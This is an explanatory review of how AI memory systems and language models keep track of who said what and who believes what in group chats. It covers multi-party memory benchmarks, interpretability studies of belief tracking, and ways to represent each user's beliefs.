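In Zep's hosted service, each thread of an ordinary chat belongs to one user. For group chats, Zep tells developers to avoid threads and add the messages to a shared graph. Developers can also mark a channel's messages as parts of one document. According to Zep's *Group graph episodes into documents*, the service then uses the other messages in the document to interpret each message's pronouns and references, which should help with replies such as Bob's.

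The hosted service also keeps the original messages, so an agent can check an extracted fact against its source. Developers can attach further information to each message, such as the speaker's account number. Zep's *Adding Messages* explains that the service copies this information onto the facts and entities it derives from the message, and searches can then filter by it. This copying is recent for user threads. Previously, the service kept the information on the message but did not pass it to the graph, according to Zep's *Filter, sort, and paginate when listing graph objects*.

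The filter doesn't fully separate speakers when they repeat or confirm each other's statements. One fact in the graph may come from several messages, and Zep includes it in the results if at least one of them passes the filter, according to material from the conference organizer AI Engineer. If Ana and Ben both said that the launch was on May 10, a search limited to Ana's messages can return a fact that also comes from Ben's. The agent has to read the original messages to find out what each of them said.

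## How well do current memory systems tell users apart?

Current memory systems do not tell users apart well on the published tests. In GroupMemBench, the best memory system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly, while BM25 keyword search over the original messages answered 43.2%. These totals also depend on other skills, such as working out dates, and the questions were chosen to be hard, so the results for particular kinds of question are more informative.

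### What do the benchmarks test?

Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to write GroupMemBench's 120,000 messages. A program represented each workplace's projects, phases and staff as a graph, then repeatedly chose who would write next, about what and in reply to whom. Each simulated employee has a role and a distinct combination of tone and style. To keep the chats from being too tidy, the program had about 5% of messages contain a mistake and a quarter of replies disagree with something.

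Every question has a named asker and belongs to one of six categories. Two of these, first-person questions and questions with ambiguous terms, were discussed earlier. Multi-hop questions require information from two or more messages that are far apart, and temporal questions concern dates and durations. Abstention questions are about something nobody mentioned, so the right response is to say that the messages don't contain the answer. The last category covers decisions that changed.

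A question entered the benchmark only if a baseline agent, working from retrieved messages, got it wrong. Whenever the agent got it right, a model rewrote the question to make it harder and the agent tried again.

SocialMemBench covers groups of friends, families, clubs and acquaintances. Owolabi used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 430 fictional people and their chats, with a record of where each planted fact appears. The process rejected questions that a keyword search could answer, and a human reviewer checked the rest.

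Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced EverMemBench in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to simulate a year at a company with 170 employees and five projects. Each project's three group chats total about 845,000 tokens on average. Some questions require the model to recall a fact, while others require it to apply a company rule to a new case or reply as a particular employee would.

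| Benchmark | Groups | Messages | Questions | Does each question have a named asker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMemBench | 4 workplaces, 6 to 18 people each | 120,000 | 715 | Yes |
| SocialMemBench | 43 social groups, 4 to 30 people each | 7,355 | 1,031 | No |
| EverMemBench | 5 projects, 32 to 46 people each | 51,023 | 2,400 | No |

(The 715 is a calculation from GroupMemBench's published percentages. The released version has 745 questions.) All three benchmarks test whether a system can identify who said or did something, but only GroupMemBench tests whether it takes account of who is asking.

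### Answering the person who asks

The GroupMemBench results use the setup described earlier, in which GPT-4o mini does any rewriting and GPT-5 answers the questions. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the last column includes the questions about changed decisions.

| Method | First-person | Ambiguous terms | Multi-hop | Temporal | Abstention | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
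| Hindsight | 40.8 | 37.7 | 42.3 | 54.9 | 77.1 | 46.0 |
| BM25 | 40.8 | 14.2 | 40.1 | 54.9 | 78.0 | 43.2 |
| HippoRAG | 42.9 | 30.2 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 39.7 |
| Dense retrieval | 46.9 | 21.7 | 36.3 | 32.7 | 75.2 | 38.0 |
| A-Mem | 46.9 | 26.4 | 35.2 | 23.5 | 67.9 | 35.1 |
| MemGPT | 28.6 | 20.8 | 22.5 | 12.4 | 78.0 | 28.2 |
| Mem0 | 20.4 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 25.7 |
| GraphRAG | 14.3 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 5.6 | 67.0 | 20.6 |

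The first-person column is the most direct test of telling users apart, but it appears to contain only 49 questions, since 23 out of 49 is 46.9% and 20 out of 49 is 40.8%. The top five methods are therefore within three questions of each other. Mem0 got 10 right and GraphRAG 7, so the column distinguishes the weakest systems from the leaders but can't rank the leaders. The per-workplace results imply that 43 of the 49 questions come from Technology and Finance and two from Healthcare.

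A correct answer to a first-person question doesn't prove that the system used the asker's identity. If only one person asked for help with formatting rules, a search for "formatting rules" may find the right message no matter who is asking. GroupMemBench gives each question a single asker, and Yang and colleagues don't report what happens when somebody else asks it. Asking "When is my review?" once as Ana and once as Ben, with the same stored memory, would directly measure how the asker's identity affects the answer.

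Hindsight answered 329 questions correctly overall, and BM25 answered 309. Hindsight's lead comes entirely from questions about ambiguous terms, where it got 40 right and BM25 got 15. On all other questions, BM25 was slightly ahead, 294 to 289. Yang and colleagues attribute Hindsight's success with ambiguous terms to its notes, which paraphrase and combine several messages and so can connect a manager's word with an engineer's. Building those notes for the four workplaces cost $128 in model calls, while BM25's index needed no model calls. In Technology, the workplace with the most participants, BM25 scored 46.0% and Hindsight scored 41.8%.

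Systems also get credit in the totals for not answering. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 15%, because 109 of the 715 questions are about things nobody mentioned. Mem0 got 90 of its 184 correct answers on these questions. Without them, its score falls to 15.5%, compared with 37.0% for BM25 and 40.4% for Hindsight. Yang and colleagues think Mem0 did so well on these questions because it stores little, not because it judges well when to refuse.

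Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reran several of these methods with a Qwen model on the released version of the benchmark in *Propose, Verify, Commit*. BM25 scored 45.5%, close to its original result, but Mem0 rose from 25.7% to 42.9%. The models differ between the two studies, and the Mem0 versions may too, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. Mem0 barely improved on first-person questions, from 10 correct to 12. Lu and colleagues list 49 questions in this category, which confirms the calculation above. MemOS, a memory system modeled on an operating system, scored 20.3%, and 134 of its 151 correct answers were on abstention questions.

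Lu and colleagues' own system, EGMemory, scored 68.2% overall and 67.3% on first-person questions. It stores every message with its author and links each revised decision to the version it replaced. EGMemory can also search repeatedly, using earlier results to choose the next search, while the BM25 comparison gets only one search, so part of the gain may come from the extra searches.

### Naming the person who said it

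SocialMemBench has two categories that directly test memory of who said or knew what. Attribution questions are multiple choice and ask which member of a group said something when two members have said similar things. One asks who thought the value of a photography session lay in intention rather than the number of shots. Theory-of-mind questions, named after the psychological term for understanding what others think, ask what one member knows about another. One asks what worries Priya about running on uneven ground, and what in Fatima's reply shows that she already knew about the worry. An answer must get both parts right to receive full marks.

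GPT-4o mini answered every question in the main test. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| What the model received | All questions | Attribution | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.370 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Search over original messages | 0.346 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Graphiti | 0.178 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| LangMem | 0.162 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Mem0 | 0.143 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Cognee | 0.120 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

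The attribution gap is one of the better-supported results in this literature. It is based on 80 questions from 41 groups, and the 95% confidence interval for plain search (0.73 to 0.90) is well above Graphiti's (0.37 to 0.56). If the questions have the usual four options, Cognee did no better than guessing.

Owolabi attributes the 0.82 to "string matching rather than social reasoning", because every original message is labeled with its speaker's name. Once the search has found the remark about photography, the model only has to read the label. This is a good way for an agent in a team chat to find out who said something. It works less well for the question about Priya and Fatima, because no single label contains the answer. The model has to find Priya's worry in one message and recognize from another that Fatima knew about it.

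GPT-4o mini's own limits account for some of the low theory-of-mind scores. With the full conversation, it scored 0.79 in this category in ten of the smaller groups, but that result covers only ten questions. Larger groups weren't always harder. With the full conversation, its overall score was 0.48 in groups of 4 to 6, fell to 0.26 in groups of 8 to 10, and rose to 0.40 in groups of 15 or more.

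Plain search over the original messages still beat the memory systems when Owolabi switched to a better answering model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 15 of the groups. Search scored 0.35, and the best of the four memory systems scored 0.23. Owolabi also tested two experimental designs that store social information explicitly, and one reached 0.78 on attribution.

*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a newer benchmark for group assistants, summarizes this research as showing that single-user memory systems confuse speakers or overwrite earlier statements. Accuracy scores alone can't establish that, since a system can also name the wrong person because it found nothing and guessed. Reading the wrong answers helps. In *H2HMem*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) read 100 failures by three methods on conversations that include images, and between 32% and 37% were speaker errors, depending on the method.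 In one such error, a model given the whole conversation attributed a photographed recipe to the wrong person.

Zhu and colleagues group misread references with wrong names, so the share of plain misattributions is lower than the share for the whole category. Failures to match text with an image were more common, at 44% to 48%. Only five of the benchmark's 25 conversations have more than two participants, so it is weak evidence about large groups.

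### Is the evidence missing or misread?

Yang and colleagues divided GroupMemBench errors by whether the message containing the answer had reached GPT-5. Leaving out abstention questions, it never arrived for 41% to 79% of questions, depending on the method. For another 7% to 24%, GPT-5 had the message and still answered wrongly. (The stated number of questions in this breakdown doesn't match the main results, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.)

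Questions with ambiguous terms are an exception. GPT-5 answered fewer than 40% of them correctly with nearly every method, even when it had the right message. Finding a message about "PPO" doesn't help much if the model doesn't connect it to a question from a manager who calls the same thing "alignment".

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of missing evidence more directly by giving models either a project's whole conversation or only the messages needed for the answer. Their 249 multi-hop questions involve tracing one person's work across chats, such as finding who owned a task and then what that person worked on next.

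| Model | Correct with the whole conversation | Correct with only the relevant messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.5% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.4% | 98.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0% | 37.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, models scored 26% when given the relevant evidence, but its results show that they got this score when given the whole conversation. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini could clearly combine the facts once they had them. Llama 4 Scout often refused to answer because the evidence looked fragmented.

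Gemini 3 Flash answered 97.7% of single-fact questions correctly from the same conversations, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. Hu and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of keeping track of many speakers and groups. They also point out that average accuracy fell from 54.5% when the evidence came from one chat to 33.6% with two chats and 19.7% with three.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Removing the irrelevant messages shortens the text, takes out similar tasks that could mislead the model and brings the useful facts together, all at once. Questions that span three chats may also be harder in other ways. A cleaner test would keep the text the same and change only how many people wrote it.

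Whether a memory system helps depends on the model that uses it. With GPT-4.1 mini, the four systems that Hu and colleagues tested raised multi-hop accuracy from 2.4% to between 8.0% and 18.9%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the same systems lowered it from 26.5% to between 5.6% and 10.8%. Across all questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.6% with the whole conversation and at most 59.3% with a memory system. The memory systems did reduce the model's input from nearly a million tokens per question to between 1,000 and 3,000.

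### Why does plain search do so well?

An original message keeps the sender, date and exact words together. A system that rewrites messages must decide what to keep before anyone asks a question. In GroupMemBench, GPT-4o mini makes that decision, while BM25 keeps the original text and GPT-5, a much stronger model, does all the interpreting. The comparison is therefore partly between two models. Using a better model to rewrite the messages might narrow the gap, although GPT-4o didn't do so for Graphiti.

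The message headers probably help BM25 as well. The formatting-rules question named a project phase that also appeared in the header of User_13's message. Keyword search is good at matching such names and dates, which may be why BM25 scored 54.9% on temporal questions and dense retrieval only 32.7%. Ordinary chat messages have a sender, a time and a channel, but not usually a project phase. If many GroupMemBench questions name the phase, BM25 has an advantage on this benchmark that it would lose in ordinary chat.

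The selection of questions, by contrast, put search methods such as BM25 at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a retrieval baseline had failed, which removed many that search handles well. They removed questions that Mem0 or Hindsight handle well only if search also answered them. BM25's near tie with the best memory system is therefore more impressive.

Search also uses fewer tokens. In Zheng and colleagues' figures for GroupMemBench, BM25 used about 1,300 tokens per question and Mem0 used about 54,500, including each question's share of the tokens used to build the memory. On EverMemBench, which has fewer messages and more questions, Mem0 used about 7,900. A team that asks many questions about the same conversations would lower that share further.

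Plain search scores lower than memory systems on some benchmarks. When Lu and colleagues ran EverMemBench, BM25 scored 30.4%, Mem0 51.3% and A-Mem 56.5%. In H2HMem's five group conversations, A-Mem scored 0.60 and dense retrieval 0.49. BM25 probably did poorly on EverMemBench because 1,638 of the 2,400 questions require the model to apply a rule or infer somebody's style, skills or role. A person's writing style isn't stated in any one message, so a search that returns ten messages may not show it.

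Those 1,638 questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing on them would give a total score of about 17%. One system in Lu and colleagues' test scored 1.9%, which suggests that it mostly failed to answer. In Hu and colleagues' original test, MemOS was the best of the four memory systems with each of the three models, averaging between 42% and 59%, but it scored 25.0% in the rerun. Setup can evidently affect scores as much as design does. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) sensibly keeps simple search as a comparison, since a more complex system isn't necessarily better.

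### How much do the scores reveal about real groups?

GroupMemBench scores are better suited to comparing systems than to predicting how often one will fail, because the selection process removed easy questions, and people ask plenty of those. An agent that scores 46% would not necessarily get more than half of a real team's questions wrong.

The choice of model also limits what we can conclude from these scores. Both GroupMemBench and SocialMemBench used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to build memories. Given SocialMemBench's full conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.37. The comparison favors Claude, which wrote the questions and graded its own answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a stronger model would do much better with the same text.

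Automatic grading adds some noise. In GroupMemBench, the researchers agreed with GPT-5's grades on 99 of the 100 answers they checked. In SocialMemBench, a human annotator agreed with GPT-4o mini's grades on 42 of 50 open-ended answers.

All the conversations in the three main benchmarks are synthetic. Yang and colleagues compared theirs with a month of their own real group chats, and GPT-5, which had written the synthetic messages, rated the two similarly on qualities such as naturalness and coherence. GroupMemBench identifies people by labels such as User_13, which are always correct and unique to each person. A real team may have two Bens, or somebody who pastes in a colleague's message without saying whose it is. Plain search over labeled text depends on those labels, so it would probably lose some of its advantage in real chats.

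Some evidence from real chats has begun to appear. In *EGCForest*, Cui, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system that keeps the original messages and indexes them by channel, person and project document. They report that it beat plain search and existing memory systems on GroupMemBench, EverMemBench and a company's internal benchmark. Its largest reported lead over MemOS was 20.85 percentage points.

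## Can language models themselves keep track of who believes what?

In GroupMemBench, GPT-5 sometimes had the right message and still answered wrongly, so a better memory won't fix every error. To test a model separately from its memory, researchers give it a text that is short enough to read in full and keeps every name. Some count the model's correct answers, and others trace how it reaches them.

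### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote very simple stories for *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "beer". When asked what he believes the cup contains, it should answer "unknown", unless the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions.

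For each word, a language model holds a long list of numbers, which it adjusts in a series of layers. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B uses some of these numbers to mark the order of the characters, objects and drinks in a story. For example, it marks Bob as the first character and Carla as the second. In the middle layers, the model copies the markers for each character and object to the drink that belongs with them.

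| Word | Markers held there |
|---|---|
| beer | first character, first object, first drink |
| coffee | second character, second object, second drink |

When the model reads "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", it picks up the markers for the first character and the first object. It compares them with the markers at each drink, finds the match at "beer" and retrieves the marker "first drink". It then uses that marker to retrieve the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

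The comparison relies on attention, the operation that lets a model draw information from earlier words. The weight that position $t$ gives to an earlier position $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $q_t$ and $k_s$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the model computes at the two positions. The markers from the question help determine $q_t$, and the markers at each drink help determine $k_s$. When they match, the product is large and that drink gets most of the weight.

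To test this account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of stories, copied some of its internal numbers from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. The most telling test starts with a story whose answer is coffee, the second drink mentioned. The other story reverses the order of the people and objects and uses new drinks, so its answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the numbers at the last position before the answer from the tea story into the coffee story. The model should output "tea" if those numbers held the answer itself, but "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, if they held only the marker "first drink". "Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories.

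When the researchers copied the numbers at any layer from 34 to 52 of the model's 80, the answer changed to "beer". When they copied them after layer 56, it changed to "tea" in all 80 pairs. The best explanation is that the model determines which drink to name before it retrieves the word.

If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, another lookback brings in information about Carla when the model processes the question. That information is probably Carla's character marker, but the researchers couldn't be certain with only two characters.

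The experiments explain how a model gets these questions right, but they don't show that models usually do, because the researchers chose capable models and used only stories that the model had answered correctly. Llama 3 70B answered 95% of the questions correctly when the story didn't mention who could see whom and 92% when it did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72% and 31%. The stories also had only two characters who each acted once, and nobody has shown that order markers still work in a chat where 18 people write thousands of messages.

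### A switch between belief and reality

The restaurant stories don't test whether a model can track what is really in the bottle. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gave models texts that state both a belief and the truth, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". An agent faces the same problem when Ben thinks the launch is on May 3 but it is really on May 10.

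One of the two components Steele and colleagues found, the value slot, is a small part of the model's internal numbers that holds the color. Copying it from a text about a red cup into a text about a blue one changes the answer from blue to red. The slot works the same way for beliefs and facts, since the part that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real color, with 87% to 95% of the effect.

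The other component, the router, acts as a switch at the end of the question. The researchers copied it from an unrelated text, in which somebody believes that a different object has a different color, into questions about the cup's real color. In every test, the model then answered with the color Anna believed the cup to be. The color from the unrelated text never appeared in the answers, which suggests that the router does not contain a color. Copying a separate switch for reality changed answers from the believed color to the real one just as reliably. Removing the belief switch from the model OLMo-2 7B reduced its correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

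An agent can therefore use the same messages to answer "When is the launch?" and "When does Ben think the launch is?", with the wording of the question determining the answer. When a question didn't specify whose view to give, the models usually gave the real color.

A text can state a belief or leave the reader to infer it from what someone saw. The model stored both kinds in the same slot, but only the inferred beliefs depended on who saw what. Changing which painter the observer had seen changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases.

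They also tested GPT-4o mini on a combination that resembles Ben's missed meeting. The text stated a character's belief about an object's color, and then somebody repainted the object. If the character saw this, the model correctly updated the belief 91% of the time. If the character didn't see it, the model correctly kept the old belief 84% of the time.

Nested beliefs were harder for small models. A model was told that Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red, then had to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The basic version of Qwen2.5 7B got 9% right, the version trained to follow instructions got 94%, and larger models made no errors. Llama 3.1 8B scored 88% on one type of story but 57% to 65% on another, where it mostly guessed from the order of the sentences.

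These controlled tests use a few sentence patterns, and the work on internal components covers only models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Much larger models may do something similar, but the researchers couldn't examine the internal components of the commercial ones.

### Does another speaker confuse the model?

In the MultiWOZ dataset, one user asks an agent about hotels, restaurants, trains and the like. Song and colleagues extended it with a second user, who comments or makes suggestions without changing what the first user wants. After every turn, the tested model had to list all the details of the request so far, and the turn counted as wrong if any detail was wrong.

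| Model | Correct turns with one user | Change with a second user, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | −1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.3% | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | −1.1 |

The largest drop was 7.1 points, for GPT-4o on train bookings. Song and colleagues call the overall decline substantial, but it is small compared with the errors these models already made with one user. Some of the decline may come from the extra text, since the study didn't test a version in which the first user wrote the additional lines. Because the second user never wants anything different, the test measures distraction rather than whether a model can keep two people's wishes apart, which would probably be harder.

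FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, comes closer to a real group. Its conversations are small talk in which people leave, miss something and return, and its questions ask who knows what. A LessWrong post, *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, describes a rerun of a fifth of the benchmark on models from 2026. The strictest score counts a scenario as correct only if the model answers every question about the participants' knowledge correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% in the rerun, and the human reference score is 87.5%. (The rerun used a different grading method, so the improvement is approximate.)

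Models did better when choosing between two possible beliefs than when listing everyone who knew a fact. An agent deciding whom to tell about a new launch date has to make this kind of list. Claude Opus 4.8 counted a man who joined late as having heard a story told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and didn't count someone as knowing what he had just heard unless there was an explicit statement that he knew it.

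The agent may also have to recognize beliefs when it writes its notes, before anyone asks about them. *OmniToM* (2026) tested ten models, with GPT-5 grading the extraction stage, and found that models extracted facts from stories more reliably than the beliefs of particular characters. This is another reason to keep the original messages.

### Can a model acknowledge a false belief?

In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested language models on a seemingly easy task. A user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, and then asks, "Do I believe that?" The correct answer is yes whether or not the claim is true. In the published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true claims to 64.4% for false ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which was built to reason before answering,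 fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, the models corrected the claim instead of acknowledging the belief. Models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that…"), they were only 1.6% less likely to do so.

If Ben wrongly thinks the launch is on May 3, for example, the agent could correctly tell his teammate Ana that he thinks so, but fail to confirm it when Ben asks, "Do I think the launch is on May 3?" Changing the question to "Does Ben think…?" before the model sees it might help.

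Models seem to fail mostly because they misunderstand the task. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) reports that results vary with the verb introducing the belief, and that models tend to check the claim when they should confirm what the user said. Adding one instruction raised accuracy on false claims across the verbs tested. This fits Steele and colleagues' finding that models usually give the real color when a question doesn't specify a point of view, though neither study tests whether the two effects have the same cause.

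A useful reply to Ben would acknowledge his belief and correct it: "You wrote that the launch was on May 3, but Ana has moved it to May 10." Models don't always make the correction this clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes replies to factual errors that mix disagreement with hedging and phrases that sound like agreement. In a group chat, a colleague who skims a reply like this could think the agent had confirmed May 3.

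### Telling voices apart

In a meeting, the model has to work out who is speaking before it can use the speaker's name. *MSU-Bench* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that take audio directly, using 2,300 multiple-choice questions about phone calls, meetings, podcasts and films in Chinese and English. Scores ranged from 19%, worse than guessing among the four options, to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. The best open model, MiMoAudio, scored 56%. Gemini models helped write the questions, which may have favored them, although people checked and revised every question.

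One wrong option for each question contains something that was really said, but by another person. On questions that require reasoning about the conversation, this accounted for 67% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 53% of MiMoAudio's. Sun, Wang and colleagues conclude that attribution becomes the main weakness as models improve. That doesn't mean better models confuse speakers more often. Gemini got only 16% of these questions wrong and MiMoAudio 36%, so the wrong speaker accounts for about 11% of all Gemini's answers and 19% of MiMoAudio's. (These are rough figures, because the published error shares don't add up to 100%.)

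Accuracy also depended on how the question identified the speaker. On the simpler questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 64% when the question gave only a time span in the recording, and 84% when it gave several clues, such as the time and a quotation. An agent that stores the time and a quotation with each note from a meeting should be able to check more easily who was speaking.

Many systems instead turn speech into a labeled transcript and give that to a text model. *M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this conversion hurts performance by giving the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, different transcripts of the same recordings. The model had to answer questions about details such as a place or an object that a particular speaker mentioned.

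| Transcript | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Correct words and speaker labels | 95.8% |
| AssemblyAI, a commercial service | 91.9% |
| DiariZen and Whisper, open tools for separating speakers and recognizing words | 78.6% |

The 17-point difference between the first and last rows comes from the transcript, since the model stayed the same. The difference also reflects misheard words, so it overstates the effect of wrong speaker labels alone.

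In another task, the model must decide whether the same person said or did two things. Even with correct transcripts, Llama got only 58% right, where guessing would get about half. Kwon and colleagues conclude that accurate transcripts aren't enough. That may be true for small models, but they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters with the correct transcripts, and a current model could well do much better.

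### When the name is wrong or missing

A missing name can stop a lookback from working. When Prakash and colleagues asked about Bob after a story that mentioned only David and Carla, the model answered "unknown". They then copied in the model's internal numbers for "Bob" from a story that included him, and the answer changed to "beer".

An alias can cause the same problem. If Ben posts as "bw_design" and Ana asks what Ben wants, the messages may contain nothing that connects the two names. A cautious model will respond "I don't know." If the software has a directory of accounts and nicknames, it can easily fix this by adding each person's real name before passing the messages to the model.

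Shared accounts are more dangerous because nothing appears to be missing. Suppose a family uses one tablet, logged in as Ana, and Ben types "I'm allergic to nuts." The agent will record that Ana has the allergy, and may then recommend a peanut sauce to Ben. Even a better model can't identify who typed the message without another clue, such as a signature. It is safer to record that the message came from Ana's account and leave open whose allergy it is. The agent should ask who wrote a message about an allergy, but asking the same about a song request would just be annoying.

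The author label on a quoted or forwarded message can be correct and still mislead. Ben might paste "I can't do Fridays", which Ana had sent him privately. The author field contains Ben's name, but "I" means Ana. If he adds nothing, the agent will probably stop scheduling Ben on Fridays. If he adds "Ana wrote:", the agent can record Ben as the speaker and Ana as the person who holds the belief. Its only evidence is still Ben's message, and he may have shortened the quotation or left out context.

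Software that separates voices can put two people under one label or split one person across two labels. The same errors can occur when graph memories match names. Keeping the recording, or at least the time of each remark, makes it possible to correct the labels later.

People can also mistake one another's identity. In one FANToM scenario, Collin describes a family tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, and Nina later comes in and says she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there. The model answered that he believes she does know, since he seems to have taken her for Elena. The benchmark counted this sensible reading as an error. An agent that silently replaced "Elena" with "Nina" in Collin's greeting would delete the only evidence for that reading, so agents should store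 corrected labels alongside the original words.

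## How can each user's beliefs be represented?

An agent that stores every message with its author's name still needs a way to record what each person believes. Suppose Ana announces in the team channel that Friday's lunch is at Luigi's, and Ben replies, "Fine." Caro then writes in a design channel that Ana never reads, "Ben hates Luigi's. He just didn't want to argue." The table lists six ways to store these people's beliefs, from simplest to richest.

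| Representation | What the agent can look up | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A separate store for each user | What Ben wrote | What Ben was replying to, and what others wrote about him |
| One log with speaker labels | Who wrote what, and in what order | Which messages concern Ben |
| Facts filed by subject | What people have written about Ben | Whether Luigi's is the group's decision or only Ana's wish |
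| Records with speaker, subject, scope, time and evidence | Who claims that Ben hates Luigi's, and in which message | Who went along with the decision without liking it |
| A graph with edges for dissent and knowledge | Who disliked the choice, and who knows about it | What Ana wrongly believes about Ben |
| Nested beliefs | Whether Ana thinks Ben is happy with Luigi's | Anything deeper than the stored levels |

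A capable model given all three messages could probably work out every answer from the log alone. With the richer representations, the system interprets messages when it stores them rather than when it answers. This adds no evidence, but it makes the results easier to find. It also gives the system more chances to record something false.

### From separate stores to a graph

One advantage of separate stores in a group is that Ben's preference can't overwrite Ana's. Yang and colleagues criticize memory systems for resolving conflicting statements by overwriting the older one. But separate stores also split up exchanges, so Ben's contains "Fine." without the announcement he was answering. A single log keeps the exchange together but leaves all the interpreting to the search and the answering model.

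Owolabi built an experimental system, Subject-Mem, that files each fact under the person it is about. GPT-4o mini extracts the person and the fact, so Caro's remark would become "[About: Ben] hates Luigi's", with Caro's name in a separate field. A search for Ben's tastes can then find the remark, but the answering model must also be given the speaker's name, as with Nadia's remark about Rafe.

Zheng and colleagues give each record five fields besides the source, owner and scope described earlier. The record of Caro's remark has Caro as its source, Ben as its owner and a personal scope, whereas Ana's announcement would have group scope. The content is that Ben hates Luigi's, the event is Friday's lunch, and the time is when Caro wrote the message. The state shows whether a newer record has replaced this one, and the evidence field links to Caro's original message, which the system keeps verbatim.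 A language model selects what to record, but ordinary code fills in the time and the evidence link, so the model can't fabricate either.

When a question concerns everyone in the group, this system makes a row for each person on the roster. If it has no record for someone, it searches that person's original messages, and if it finds nothing there, it leaves the row visibly empty. The agent can then report that it knows nothing about Dana's view instead of leaving Dana out.

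A record could also include how someone came to hold a belief. *OmniToM* has models label each belief in a story by its origin, such as perception, testimony or inference. This label would help with Caro's remark, because Caro may have heard Ben complain or may only be guessing from his face.

Owolabi's other experimental system, the Social Memory Graph, has nodes for people, preferences, group norms and chat sessions. One type of edge links a person to a norm they dissent from, and another shows that one person knows something about someone else. The system follows the dissent edges to answer questions about group decisions, and the knowledge edges to answer questions about who knows what. It chooses which edges to follow using the benchmark's question categories, which a real agent would have to work out for itself.

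The lunch example shows two problems with such edges. Ben wrote "Fine.", so the only evidence for his dissent is Caro's message, and the edge needs to name Caro as its source. An edge for what people know also can't represent mistaken beliefs. Ana probably believes that Ben is happy with Luigi's, but she doesn't know it, since he apparently isn't. The agent needs a way to record her belief without treating it as true.

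### Belief operators

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, provides one. $B_a\,p$ means that person $a$ believes statement $p$. Let $a$ be Ana, $b$ be Ben, and $p$ be the statement that the launch is on May 10. Then:

- $B_b\,p$ means that Ben believes the launch is on May 10.
- $B_b\,\neg p$ means that Ben believes it is not on May 10.
- $\neg B_b\,p$ means that Ben doesn't believe it is on May 10, perhaps because he has no idea.
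- $B_a B_b\,p$ means that Ana believes Ben believes it is on May 10.
- $B_b B_a\,p$ means that Ben believes Ana believes it is on May 10.

None of these formulas implies $p$ or follows from it, so an agent can correct the launch date without changing anybody's belief. The position of "not" also matters. If memory contains nothing from Ben about the launch, that doesn't establish $B_b\,\neg p$, or even $\neg B_b\,p$, because Ben may have read the date somewhere the agent can't see.

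In the standard theory, people believe whatever is true in every situation they consider possible. Awkwardly, this implies that if Ben believes the launch is on May 10 and the rehearsal is the day before, he also believes the rehearsal is on May 9, even if he has never worked that out. An agent that draws this conclusion should mark it as its own inference, not as something Ben said.

The notation also provides no way to find out what Ben believes. A memory can store "Ben wrote that Luigi's is fine" as a fact and "Ben likes Luigi's" as a conclusion that may be wrong.

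### How sure is Ben, and how sure is the agent?

A system needs numbers to represent uncertain conclusions, and it must specify whose confidence each number measures. For example, "Ben, May 10, 70%" could mean that Ben is fairly sure of the date, or that the agent is fairly sure Ben believes it.

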